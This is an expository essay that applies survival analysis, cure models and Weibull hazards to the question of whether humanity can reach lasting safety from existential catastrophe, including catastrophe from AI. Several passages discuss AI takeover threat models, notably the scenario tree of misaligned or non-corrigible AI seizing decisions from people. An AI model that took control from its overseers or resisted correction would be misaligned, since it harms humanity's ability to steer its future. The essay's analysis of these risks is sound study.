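# Cure models and defective survival distributions as models of existential security

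## Survival, hazard and what existential security means

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a relapse, a machine failure or a death. Its standard models assume that the event eventually happens in every case, while cure models allow for cases in which it never does. Biostatisticians use cure models for diseases in which some patients never relapse, so the share of patients still well falls for a few years and then levels off above zero. A related model, the defective distribution, assigns failure times a total probability of less than one, and the remainder is the probability that failure never happens.

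The same mathematics can describe the survival of a civilization. People who study existential risk want to know whether humanity could ever reach lasting safety, or whether some catastrophe, perhaps caused by advanced AI, is certain given enough time. A survival curve that levels off above zero represents a chance of lasting safety, while one that falls to zero represents certain eventual catastrophe. Which curve applies depends on how the danger changes over very long periods, and stating this exactly requires three quantities.

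### From hazard to survival

Suppose a restaurant buys 1,000 drinking glasses and never replaces any. Each year the staff break a tenth of the glasses that are still whole, so 900 are left after one year and 810 after two. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a glass is still whole at time t, so S(1) is 0.9 and S(2) is 0.81. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of breakage at time t among the glasses that have lasted until then. It differs from the number of breakages, which falls from 100 in the first year to 90 in the second because fewer glasses remain. The hazard stays constant, so a glass that has lasted ten years is as likely to break in the next year as a new one.

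The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from the start to time t. Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, *Survival Models*, suggest thinking of it as the sum of the risks one faces along the way. It is not a probability and can be larger than one.

A few lines of algebra connect H to S. Over a very short interval dt, a glass that is whole at time t breaks with probability h(t)dt. So

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt).

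Subtracting S(t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives S′(t) = −h(t)S(t). Dividing by S(t) turns the left side into the derivative of a logarithm: the slope of ln S(t) is −h(t). Now add up both sides from 0 to t. Every glass starts out whole, so S(0) = 1 and ln S(0) = 0, which leaves ln S(t) = −H(t), or

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard λ, the cumulative hazard is λt and survival declines exponentially. For the restaurant, λ is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 a year, which is slightly more than 0.1 because the group still at risk shrinks during the year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does the same conversion for AI catastrophe, where a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of catastrophe within the year of about 11 percent.

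As t grows without bound, exp(−H(t)) goes to zero if H(t) also grows without bound. If H(t) approaches a finite limit, survival levels off at a positive plateau, which is 37 percent for a limit of 1 and 5 percent for a limit of 3. Indefinite survival therefore has positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard has a finite limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this criterion to civilization and conclude, roughly, that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is on track to grow ever safer. The finite case also occurs in everyday life. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage, where some people stay single for life, so the proportion still single never reaches zero. The hazard of marrying is still well defined, although the average time to marriage is not.

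### Catastrophe and security

For a civilization, the counterpart of a breakage is an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Survival analysis fits because the loss is permanent, so such an event can happen only once.

Authors differ on which outcomes count as a catastrophe, which matters when comparing their probabilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but people still largely run their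 own lives.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes existential security as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He considers zero risk an impossible target, but a constant low risk would not be enough. At a steady 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed. Ord therefore proposes a risk budget for the entire future. Whatever one generation uses leaves less for the others, so the risk per century has to keep falling if the budget is to last. In his illustration, a risk that starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth each century leaves a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

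Michael Aird, summarizing Ord, describes existential security as a state in which the total existential risk across all time is low. This version is easier to calculate with, because the total risk from today onward is 1 − exp(−H(∞)), where H(∞) is the cumulative hazard over all future time. To keep the total risk under 10 percent, the hazards of all future centuries must add up to less than 0.105.

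Security in this sense is a stronger condition than a finite cumulative hazard. A total of 3 is finite, but it leaves only about a 5 percent chance of survival, which is too low to count as secure. A finite total does, however, mean that any civilization that lasts long enough becomes secure, because the hazard remaining after time t, H(∞) − H(t), shrinks to zero as t grows. If the total is infinite, the remaining hazard is infinite at every date, so surviving longer never brings a civilization closer to security.

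### The argument that AI catastrophe is inevitable

A short argument is meant to show that the total hazard from AI is infinite. Once some developers can build AI systems powerful enough to take control from people, others will learn to build them too. Each year, each developer has some chance p of deploying a dangerously misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that no one can stop afterwards. If there are n developers and their failures are independent, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − p)^n for one year and (1 − p)^(nt) for t years. For any fixed p above zero, this probability shrinks geometrically towards zero as t grows, so lowering p only delays catastrophe.

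The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave a version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He compares controlling superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. The software would have to work on the first try and then stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while attackers need only one opening. Yampolskiy grants that defenders can keep up for a while but denies that they can do so indefinitely, which amounts to a claim about the cumulative hazard.

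Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a less sweeping argument. They describe four ways humanity might survive (a scientific barrier, a ban, AI systems whose goals leave people unharmed, and reliable detection and shutdown) and look for the weak point in each. Two of those weak points are also steps in the inevitability argument. A ban has to hold in a race that no single player can stop, and overseeing arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms.

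The conclusion doesn't require a fixed number of developers or independent failures. Even if safety methods improve for centuries, it holds as long as the hazard has a positive floor, a fixed level ε > 0 below which it never drops. H(t) is then at least εt, which grows without limit. For the same reason, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, a civilization that freezes its technology at any positive hazard has no chance of surviving indefinitely.

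The argument holds without a literal floor, as long as the hazard keeps climbing back above ε, for example for one year in every thousand. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a mechanism of this kind. Even if AI improves protection and destructive power equally fast, random fluctuations in the balance between them could eventually let destructive power overtake protection.

But the fact that there will always be some risk does not imply the premise that annual risk has a floor, meaning a fixed positive number it never falls below. Ord's shrinking risk is positive in every year, yet it eventually falls below any such number. People who move from "it could happen in any year" to "it will happen eventually" have usually assumed a floor without noticing. Whether AI hazard has one depends on technology and institutions, and can't be settled by algebra.

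Some models instead assume that the hazard ends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts hazard only during a "takeoff" period, which ends when AI dominates top human experts. It assumes that the danger is then over, for example because an AI still under control helps to align its successors. At full speed, the model's catastrophe probability is 75 percent, a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the survival curve plateaus at 25 percent.

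A regulatory limit on risk can also leave long-term survival an open question. Gan reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. The cap limits the rate of risk but not how long a company may incur it. One company that stayed at the cap for ten years would accumulate a hazard of about 1.2, which means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

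### A 10 percent century

Hazard curves are easier to compare when they are set to give the same risk at the start, such as a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe in the first century. This is a round number chosen for illustration, not an estimate of the actual risk. In an inevitability argument with twenty developers, the risk over the century would be 10 percent if each developer had about a 1 in 19,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

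Under a constant hazard, the first century settles everything that comes after. Survival is 0.9 to the power of the number of centuries:

| Years from now | Cumulative hazard | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 90 percent |
| 500 | 0.53 | 59 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 35 percent |
| 5,000 | 5.3 | 0.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 0.003 percent |

Half of all such civilizations are gone after about 660 years. After a million years, the probability of survival has about 457 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

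Respected work has used this curve before. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future for the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, almost exactly the calibration's rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this rate implies a chance of just over 90 percent of surviving a century, and less than one in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad also starts from a constant risk per century, and argues that high risk reduces the value of efforts to lower it.

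Assuming a constant hazard rate does little harm in a forecast for one century, but over a hundred centuries the assumption determines nearly the whole forecast. In the takeoff model, a 75 percent risk is concentrated in a short period, and the chance of survival then stays at 25 percent. A civilization with a constant hazard has a far better chance of survival for a long time, but that chance drops below 25 percent after about 1,300 years and keeps falling. Ranking two futures by their short-run risk can therefore give the wrong order for long-run survival, even when the risk estimates are precise.

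### How long is forever?

Ord expects humanity's future to run into some external limit even if all goes well, such as the death of the last stars or the decay of matter, so "forever" is too long a horizon. With an end date T, the cumulative hazard H(T) is finite for any constant rate, and the probability of reaching T is always above zero. Requiring the cumulative hazard to be finite then excludes nothing, and it is more useful to ask whether H(T) is small.

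In Aird's example, the limit lies a trillion years ahead, and humanity reduces existential risk to one in 100 trillion per year and never lowers it further. Catastrophe would be certain over infinite time, but the total risk over the trillion years available is about 1 percent. A world like this, whose hazard is positive but too small to matter over the relevant horizon, is a near-zero-hazard world.

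To keep the total risk over a trillion years to 10 percent, though, a constant hazard would have to be ten billion times lower than the calibration's. Over such long periods, it also matters which dangers the hazard includes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural catastrophes, citing an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the annual probability of human extinction from them is below one in 870,000. A risk that small is negligible over a century. But if the true rate were close to that bound, humanity would have only about one chance in three of lasting another million years, regardless of how it handled AI.

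A finite horizon also changes what the inevitability argument has to prove. The floor on the hazard must be high compared with 1/T, not just positive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think in terms of a few thousand years. Over 3,000 years, the calibration's constant hazard leaves a 4 percent chance of survival. If the hazard stayed at a floor a hundred times lower, catastrophe would still be certain in the infinite long run, but humanity would have about a 97 percent chance of surviving those 3,000 years.

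## Why a falling hazard can still make catastrophe certain

A hazard with a positive floor makes catastrophe certain in the infinite long run, but a hazard without a floor can do so too. It can fall forever, drop below any positive number, and still add up to infinity over time. The standard example is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use extensively to model failure times, according to *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

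Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* applies survival analysis to humanity and notes that a Weibull distribution results whenever the hazard changes as a power of time. In a Weibull fit he mentions to the fossil record of foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells, the extinction rate rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one that has lasted 40 million. There are also hints in other data that extinction slows slightly with age among marine plankton. Sandberg concludes that the survival of natural species is roughly exponential, so the hazard is close to constant. If humanity's hazard is going to fall steeply, the cause will have to be something other species lack, such as technology or institutions.

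### A hazard that falls forever

The Weibull distribution has two positive parameters, a shape k and a scale λ, which is now a length of time and not a rate. Its cumulative hazard is

H(t) = (t/λ)^k.

The hazard is the slope of this curve:

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1).

When k = 1, the hazard is constant at 1/λ, and when k is above 1 it rises, as it does for the foraminifera. When k is between 0 and 1, the exponent k − 1 is negative, so the hazard falls continuously and approaches zero. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports values of k of about 0.6 for AI agents working on long tasks. However, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such fits don't prove that the hazard falls within a task.

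The cumulative hazard H(t) = (t/λ)^k has a positive exponent, so it keeps growing even as h(t) shrinks. It has no upper bound, because it reaches any level M at the finite time λM^(1/k). Survival probability S(t) = exp(−H(t)) therefore tends to zero, which makes catastrophe certain.

With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard doubles each time the elapsed time quadruples. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the total grows without limit. The hazard's percentage decline per century also shrinks, from 4.7 percent between years 1,000 and 1,100 to 0.5 percent between years 10,000 and 10,100. In Ord's illustration of a risk budget, by contrast, the risk falls by a tenth every century, so its total stays finite.

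If the risk in the first century is 10 percent, the cumulative hazard H(100) is 0.105. With k = 0.5, λ is then about 9,000 years. After n centuries the cumulative hazard is 0.105 × √n, so the probability of survival is 0.9 to the power √n. This is about 72 percent at 1,000 years, 35 percent at 10,000 years and 0.003 percent at a million years.

Yet people living under this curve would see the risk fall every century. It is 10 percent in the first century, 4.3 percent in the second, about 0.5 percent in the hundredth, and about 1 in 1,900 in the ten-thousandth.

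### Ruling out security before seeing any data

No choice of k and λ gives the Weibull survival curve a plateau. It comes closest if we hold the first-century risk at 10 percent and let k shrink towards zero, which flattens the curve towards a line at 90 percent. But the Weibull family excludes k = 0, where the entire risk would fall in the first instant. Anyone who fits a Weibull distribution has therefore ruled out indefinite survival before looking at any data, and the data can only affect how quickly the fitted curve approaches zero.

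lifelines' *Time-lagged conversion rates and cure models*, a guide to a software library for survival analysis, demonstrates the problem on simulated data. Of 200 subjects, 83 experience the event and the rest never do. A survival curve estimated directly from the data, with no assumed formula, levels off at around 0.6. The guide then fits a log-logistic curve, another standard choice, which misses the plateau and would approach zero if extended.

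In the common models, the probability of survival falls to zero because the cumulative hazard is unbounded. The guide attributes this to the cumulative hazard being strictly increasing, which isn't quite the right reason. The function 1 − exp(−t) is also strictly increasing, but it never exceeds 1, so a civilization with that cumulative hazard would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting forever.

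More flexible curves don't necessarily avoid this. Statisticians who extrapolate from clinical trials sometimes use splines, curves assembled from several pieces, to follow a hazard that rises and falls repeatedly. These models usually fit the observed years well. But *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* explains that beyond the data they reduce to Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic models. In all three, the probability of survival approaches zero over time. Existential risk forecasts always extend beyond the data, so a spline's flexibility would not help there.

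### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose that the hazard from time 1 onwards is c × t^(−p), where c and p are positive constants. A larger p means a faster decline. Adding up the hazard from time 1 to a later time T gives

c × (T^(1 − p) − 1)/(1 − p) if p is not 1, and c × ln T if p = 1.

The total is finite only if p exceeds 1. In that case, T^(1 − p) shrinks to zero and the total approaches c/(p − 1). When p is below 1, T^(1 − p) grows without limit and so does the total. When p equals 1, the total is a logarithm, which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

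A Weibull hazard has p = 1 − k. Every shape between 0 and 1 corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, which is too slow a decline, and making k smaller only brings p closer to the boundary. (The test covers pure powers only. A hazard of 1/(t × ln t) falls faster than 1/t and still has an infinite total.)

In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology makes the world more dangerous over time, while safety measures that improve independently of technology multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2). If the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5), which totals 2 over all time and leaves a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If faster development makes the danger grow as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which has an infinite total, so catastrophe is certain. The hazard falls every year in both cases, so an observer who checked only whether it was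 falling could not tell them apart.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, reach the same boundary when they ask whether an entity could live forever by keeping copies of itself and replacing any that are destroyed. If the risk to a single copy falls as 1/t, its total risk is infinite, but adding one independent backup gives a positive chance of indefinite survival. Both copies would have to be destroyed in the same period, and the probability of that falls as 1/t², which has a finite total. The result depends on the risks to each copy being independent, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers that strike all copies at once to dominate in practice.

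### The borderline case

If the hazard is c/t, a civilization that has reached time t₀ survives to a later time t with probability (t₀/t)^c. This power law declines far more slowly than an exponential curve, but it still approaches zero as t goes to infinity.

With c = 1, the hazard matches the 10 percent calibration if the clock starts 900 years in the past. The hazard t years from now is 1/(900 + t), and the probability of surviving until then is 900/(900 + t), or 90 percent after a century. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic models, a planner trades consumption against safety. In the special case where the value of consumption grows as its logarithm, the hazard eventually falls as c/t, and c is exactly 1 with the values they use elsewhere for the other parameters. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that a power law can also arise from uncertainty about a constant hazard.

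Ord also discusses in a footnote whether a hazard can fall faster than 1/t. His simple answer is no, because the standard definition requires the cumulative hazard to grow without bound. He adds that one could extend the model to allow a chance of lasting forever. So the textbook definition sometimes rules out security before anyone chooses a distribution.

### Will it last as long again?

The Lindy effect in Ord's title is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer remaining lifetimes. Any steadily falling hazard produces this effect in the broad sense. For the Weibull curve with k = 0.5, the median remaining lifetime rises from about 4,300 years at the start to about 136,000 years for a civilization that has survived a million years.

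That sounds like a civilization on its way to safety, but 136,000 years is a small fraction of a million. The probability of surviving from time t to time 2t is exp(−(H(2t) − H(t))), which for a Weibull distribution is

exp(−(2^k − 1) × (t/λ)^k).

The factor 2^k − 1 is a positive constant and (t/λ)^k grows without limit, so the probability that the civilization survives to twice its current age tends to zero. With k = 0.5, this probability is 96 percent at year 100, 65 percent at year 10,000 and about 1.3 percent at year one million. Over the same period, the hazard falls to a hundredth of its level at year 100. The civilization's remaining life grows only in proportion to the square root of its age, so it becomes less and less likely to last as long again.

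Under the power law with c = 1, a civilization of any age, measured from the start of the clock, has a one-half probability of surviving to twice that age. If the total hazard is finite, this probability approaches 100 percent as the civilization ages. Long past survival therefore implies a much better chance of lasting as long again in that case than under a Weibull curve, even though the hazard has fallen throughout the civilization's history in both.

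### Certain catastrophe, a very long time from now

This does not show that a Weibull civilization is doomed on any timescale people care about. With k = 0.1, the probability of surviving n centuries is 0.9 to the power n^0.1. For a billion years, or ten million centuries, n^0.1 is about 5, so the probability of survival is about 59 percent. The median survival time is about 15 billion years.

| Years from now | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.5 | Hazard 1/(900 + t) | Weibull, k = 0.1 |
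|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 35 percent | 72 percent | 47 percent | 88 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.003 percent | 35 percent | 8 percent | 85 percent |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 0.003 percent | 0.09 percent | 77 percent |
| 1 billion | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.00009 percent | 59 percent |

All four curves approach zero over time. Any Weibull curve eventually falls below any power law, but after a billion years the curve with k = 0.1 is still hundreds of thousands of times higher than the power law. An infinite cumulative hazard makes catastrophe likely within a given period only if enough of it accumulates during that period.

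Medical statisticians meet the same situation over much shorter periods. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models* compares seven cure models fitted to the same patients. Five give estimates of the cured share between 58 and 67 percent. The best-fitting model estimates it at zero, because its long-term hazard for uncured patients is so low that it has nearly the same effect as a cure.

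The 59 percent figure depends heavily on the hazard's start date. A Weibull hazard with k below 1 is infinite at time zero, and with k = 0.1 this puts a 6.4 percent risk of catastrophe in the first year, out of 10 percent for the century. Few people would accept so high a risk for next year. Starting the hazard 80 years ago, around the time of the first nuclear weapons, removes the spike. But if the risk over the coming century is still 10 percent, the chance of surviving another billion years falls from 59 percent to about 0.6 percent. Although k is the same in both versions, the hazard falls more slowly from now on in the second because the steepest part of its decline has already passed.

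### Infinite expected lifespan

Expected lifespan is the probability-weighted average of possible lifespans, and it equals the area under the survival curve. For a constant hazard m it is 1/m, or about 950 years in the calibration. For a Weibull distribution it is finite for every value of the shape parameter k. With k = 0.5 it is about 18,000 years, roughly four times the median.

The average survival time can be infinite even when extinction is certain. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of growth and extinction risk after an AI takeover, give the example of a survival probability of 1/t. The calibrated power law, 900/(900 + t), has the same form. The average survival time is the area under the survival curve. Survival is at least one half during the first 900 years, which adds at least 450 years to the area. It is at least a quarter over the next 1,800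 years and at least one eighth over the 3,600 after that, and each of these periods also adds at least 450 years. This pattern continues forever, so the area is infinite even though the survival probability falls toward zero.

Every civilization on this curve eventually ends, half of them within 900 years. The average lifespan is infinite because a few last extremely long. Ord warns that such averages depend entirely on durations far beyond any we have evidence for, and that something outside the model could cut off the extreme values. If no civilization can outlast a trillion years, the expected lifespan under the power law drops from infinity to about 18,700 years.

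The power law has an infinite expected lifespan and the Weibull curve with k = 0.5 has a finite one, so ranking them by expected lifespan favors the power law, even though its median lifespan is almost five times shorter. An infinite expected lifespan isn't evidence of security, because any survival curve that levels off at 1 percent has one, and so do some curves that fall to zero.

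## Mixture cure models: some worlds never fail

The simplest way to give a survival curve a plateau is to assume that some members of the population can never fail. J. W. Boag seems to have been the first to do this, in a 1949 study of cancer patients from several treatment centers in England. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024) quote his reasoning in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*. The survival times of patients who died roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time followed a bell curve. Among patients whose treatment began while the disease was early and localized, the deaths would fit a similar distribution, but a large group would still be alive and free of symptoms after ten years. Boag concluded that "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment."

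Boag fitted this model to records of 121 women with breast cancer. From the same records, Maller and his coauthors estimate the cured share at 30 percent (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 48 percent). The survival curve is flat after about 90 months except for one death at just over 120 months, so even a patient who had been well for almost ten years might not have been cured.

Berkson and Gage refined the model in 1952. They gave the uncured patients a constant hazard, according to *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017). Economists now use such models for unemployed people who never find another job, and engineers use them for machines that never break down. Nobody observes the cure itself in any of these cases. A breakdown proves that a machine could fail, but a machine that still works may be unbreakable or may just not have broken yet.

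### Whether and when

A mixture cure model divides the population into two groups. A share π can never fail. The rest will fail eventually, and their survival function S0(t) falls from one to zero. Survival in the whole population is the weighted average of the two groups:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S0(t).

As t grows, the second term vanishes and survival settles at π, the cure fraction.

The incidence part of the model determines whether a unit can fail, and the latency part determines when. If a drug delays relapses but prevents none, it changes only the latency. The survival curve then falls more slowly but ends at the same plateau.

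To apply the model to civilizations, take the units to be possible worlds. In a safe world the hazard is zero, and in a vulnerable world catastrophe comes sooner or later. Suppose that 80 percent of worlds are safe and that vulnerable worlds have a half-life of 100 years, which means a constant hazard of about 0.007 a year. After a century, half of the vulnerable worlds have failed, so

S(100) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

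which matches the 10 percent calibration. After 1,000 years only about one vulnerable world in a thousand is left. Survival is then 80.02 percent, and it never drops below 80.

A 10 percent risk in the first century doesn't determine π, however. It only requires that the share of vulnerable worlds, multiplied by the fraction of them that fail within 100 years, equals 0.1. A large vulnerable group that fails slowly meets this condition as well as a small one that fails fast:

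| Cure fraction π | Half-life of vulnerable worlds | Survival at 100 years | Survival at 1,000 years | Survival at 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 658 years | 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 50 percent | 311 years | 90 percent | 55 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 years | 90 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 89 percent | 29 years | 90 percent | 89 percent | 89 percent |

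The first row is the constant hazard again. Someone who is sure of the 10 percent figure could still put the chance of lasting safety anywhere from zero to just under 90 percent.

### A falling hazard without any progress

The hazard for the whole population is the rate at which S(t) falls, divided by S(t). If h0(t) is the hazard in vulnerable worlds, this comes to

h(t) = h0(t) × (1 − π)S0(t)/S(t).

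The last factor is the share of surviving worlds that are vulnerable. In the calibrated example it starts at 20 percent and drops to 11 percent after a century, because half of the vulnerable worlds have failed by then. The risk per century therefore falls from 10 percent in the first century to 5.6 percent in the second, 2.9 percent in the third, and about 1 in 4,100 in the tenth.

The average hazard in this example falls only because vulnerable worlds drop out. No world becomes safer, since the hazard is constant in the vulnerable worlds and zero in the others. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes the population hazard as progressively "dragged down" below the hazard of the uncured. Someone who saw the failure rate fall across many civilizations could easily credit better institutions, even if no institution had changed.

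For the first few centuries, this curve is hard to distinguish from the Weibull curve with k = 0.5, which has a risk of 4.3 percent in the second century and 3.3 percent in the third. But in the tenth century, the Weibull risk is still 1.7 percent, about 70 times the mixture's. The mixture's hazard eventually halves every century, so its total over all time is finite (−ln 0.8, or about 0.22).

### The probability of being safe after surviving

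Suppose 800 of 1,000 civilizations are in safe worlds and 200 are in vulnerable ones. After a century, 100 of the vulnerable civilizations have failed. Of the 900 that remain, 800 are in safe worlds, so a random survivor has an 800/900 chance, or about 89 percent, of being in a safe world.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. A safe world survives to time t with probability one, so

P(safe, given survival to t) = 1 × π/S(t).

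The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of safety and double every century, because the vulnerable group halves while the safe group stays the same size. The probability of being safe is 94 percent after two centuries, passes 95 percent after about 225 years and reaches 99 percent after about 460.

The same calculation can help doctors decide which cancer patients could receive an organ transplant. Maller and colleagues describe a study of more than 10.5 million cancer cases that estimated each patient's probability of being cured. It concluded that transplants are reasonable for patients who are very likely to be cured. Stata's *Mixture cure models for survival data* gives an example in which some patients reach the end of a study without the event but are probably not cured. It uses artificial data on 770 patients with implanted eye lenses, 355 of whom had no calcium deposits on the lens by the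 end of the study. The model predicts that 98 of those 355 are more likely than not to develop deposits later.

Under the calibration, surviving one century is fairly weak evidence of being in a safe world. Since S(100) is 0.9 whatever the cure fraction is, surviving the century multiplies the probability of being in a safe world by 1/0.9. A probability of 50 percent would rise to only 56 percent.

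### One civilization instead of many patients

Maller and his coauthors are estimating a frequency when they estimate that 30 percent of Boag's patients were cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) advises reading mixture cure models as descriptions of the proportions in a population, and warns against using them to classify individuals. But there is only one human civilization, and its world is either safe or vulnerable. If the world is safe, its true survival curve is flat at 100 percent, and if it is vulnerable, the curve falls to zero. The curve that levels off at 80 percent describes the expectations of someone who is 80 percent confident that this world is safe, so π has become a credence, or degree of belief.

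Oncologists who disagree about π, the cured share, can follow more patients for longer. When π is the probability that humanity is in a safe world, there are no other humanities to count, and people who disagree about it may agree on every observed fact. They have to argue about what makes a world safe, for example whether defenses can keep up with weapons, and how likely this world is to qualify.

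Treating π as a credence also gives "raising π" two meanings. A better cancer drug raises the cured share by curing people, but a credence can rise either because someone has made the world safer or because someone has discovered that it was already safe. A proof that a feared weapon is physically impossible would raise π without preventing any catastrophe. Such a proof might still be worth having, since it would free up resources for other dangers, but this value is different from that of removing a real danger.

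The division into two groups is also cruder for civilizations than for lenses. *Cure models* (2026) notes that the standard mixture model fixes who is immune at time zero, and develops an extension in which subjects can become immune later. The standard version suits facts of nature, such as whether a cheap way to destroy civilization exists, better than it suits institutions. A world that could build lasting safeguards within 200 years, but might fail before then, belongs to neither group.

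### A scenario tree for AI

Growiec and Prettner lay out the possible outcomes of advanced AI as a decision tree. They don't call it a cure model, but it has the same structure, since some branches end in doom and the others don't. The tree has four junctions:

- Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period with probability p1.
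- If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere, with probability p2.
- If it takes over, its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing (it is misaligned) with probability p3.
- If its goals are good at first, it is non-corrigible with probability p4, which means that it fails to correct them when circumstances or knowledge change.

Two of the five resulting branches lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

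p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

One of their illustrations sets all four probabilities to one half:

| Branch | Probability | With every p at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p1 | 50 percent |
| Transformative AI without a takeover | p1(1 − p2) | 25 percent |
| Takeover by an aligned, corrigible AI | p1p2(1 − p3)(1 − p4) | 6.25 percent |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | p1p2p3 | 12.5 percent |
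| Takeover by an aligned but non-corrigible AI | p1p2(1 − p3)p4 | 6.25 percent |

The probabilities of the first three branches add up to a π of about 81 percent, close to the 80 percent in the calibrated example. In the third branch, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, the extinction hazard is zero, so humanity survives indefinitely, and the economy grows extremely fast.

These probabilities are credences. Growiec and Prettner write that there are no precedents or close analogies, and offer rough guesses chosen to match the range of expert opinion. Their illustrative probabilities of doom range from 0.01 to 95 percent. Quite different views can also produce the same π. If transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over (p3 = 0.3), then p4 = 0.5 again gives a π of about 80 percent. Most of the safety in this case comes from people staying in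 control, and none of it from AI failing to arrive.

The four junctions make up the incidence part of the model, and the latency depends on how a takeover goes wrong. An AI that doesn't care about people at all might cause extinction at once. One that values only some of the things people need might keep them alive until it finds a technology that lets it stop supplying the rest. An AI with locked-in goals might do nothing about the side effects of rapid growth, which would gradually raise the hazard. Growiec and Prettner point out that their work allows for delay, whereas the economist Charles Jones treats the development of transformative AI as a one-off risk.

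As a model of long-run survival, the tree is weakest at its first two branches. The probability p1 covers only a set period, so a world without transformative AI at the end of that period may get it in the next one. If each new period brings the same 50 percent chance, transformative AI eventually arrives, and π falls from 81 to 62.5 percent. The second branch may also offer only temporary safety. Growiec and Prettner themselves argue that keeping slow human decision-makers in charge would leave large gains unused, and that competition would make this unsustainable in the longer run. If a takeover also eventually happens, π is (1 − p3)(1 − p4), or 25 percent. Most of the original 81 percent would then be worlds where the danger had only been postponed, like patients who relapse after a trial ends.

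### Cured of one cause, or of all

Growiec and Prettner add a caveat in a footnote. Humanity survives indefinitely in the cornucopia scenario only if we ignore extinction risks unrelated to AI. A small background hazard m would make eventual extinction certain, as any constant hazard does. In the mixture model, it multiplies the whole survival function:

S(t) = exp(−mt) × (π + (1 − π)S0(t)).

If m is one in a million per year, the calibrated example hardly changes at first. Survival is 79.9 percent after 1,000 years and 79 percent after 10,000. But it keeps falling instead of levelling off, to 29 percent after a million years and close to zero after ten million.

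Cancer researchers routinely face this problem, because people cured of cancer still die of other things. They usually divide the patients' survival by that of the general population. *Estimating the loss of lifetime function using flexible parametric relative survival models* applies the mixture formula to this ratio, which can level off even though survival itself does not. For a civilization, we can likewise divide S(t) by exp(−mt). The result again levels off, at the probability of never suffering an AI catastrophe in a hypothetical world without other dangers.

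In *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues (2026) applied this method to data from 531 patients with an advanced blood cancer that doctors had long considered incurable. They assumed that cured patients die at the same rate as other Americans of their age and sex, and estimated that 42 percent were cured (confidence interval 33 to 52 percent). The rate of progression fell from 6.8 percent a year in the first five years to 0.6 percent a year after year 15. Fewer than half of the deaths were due to lymphoma.

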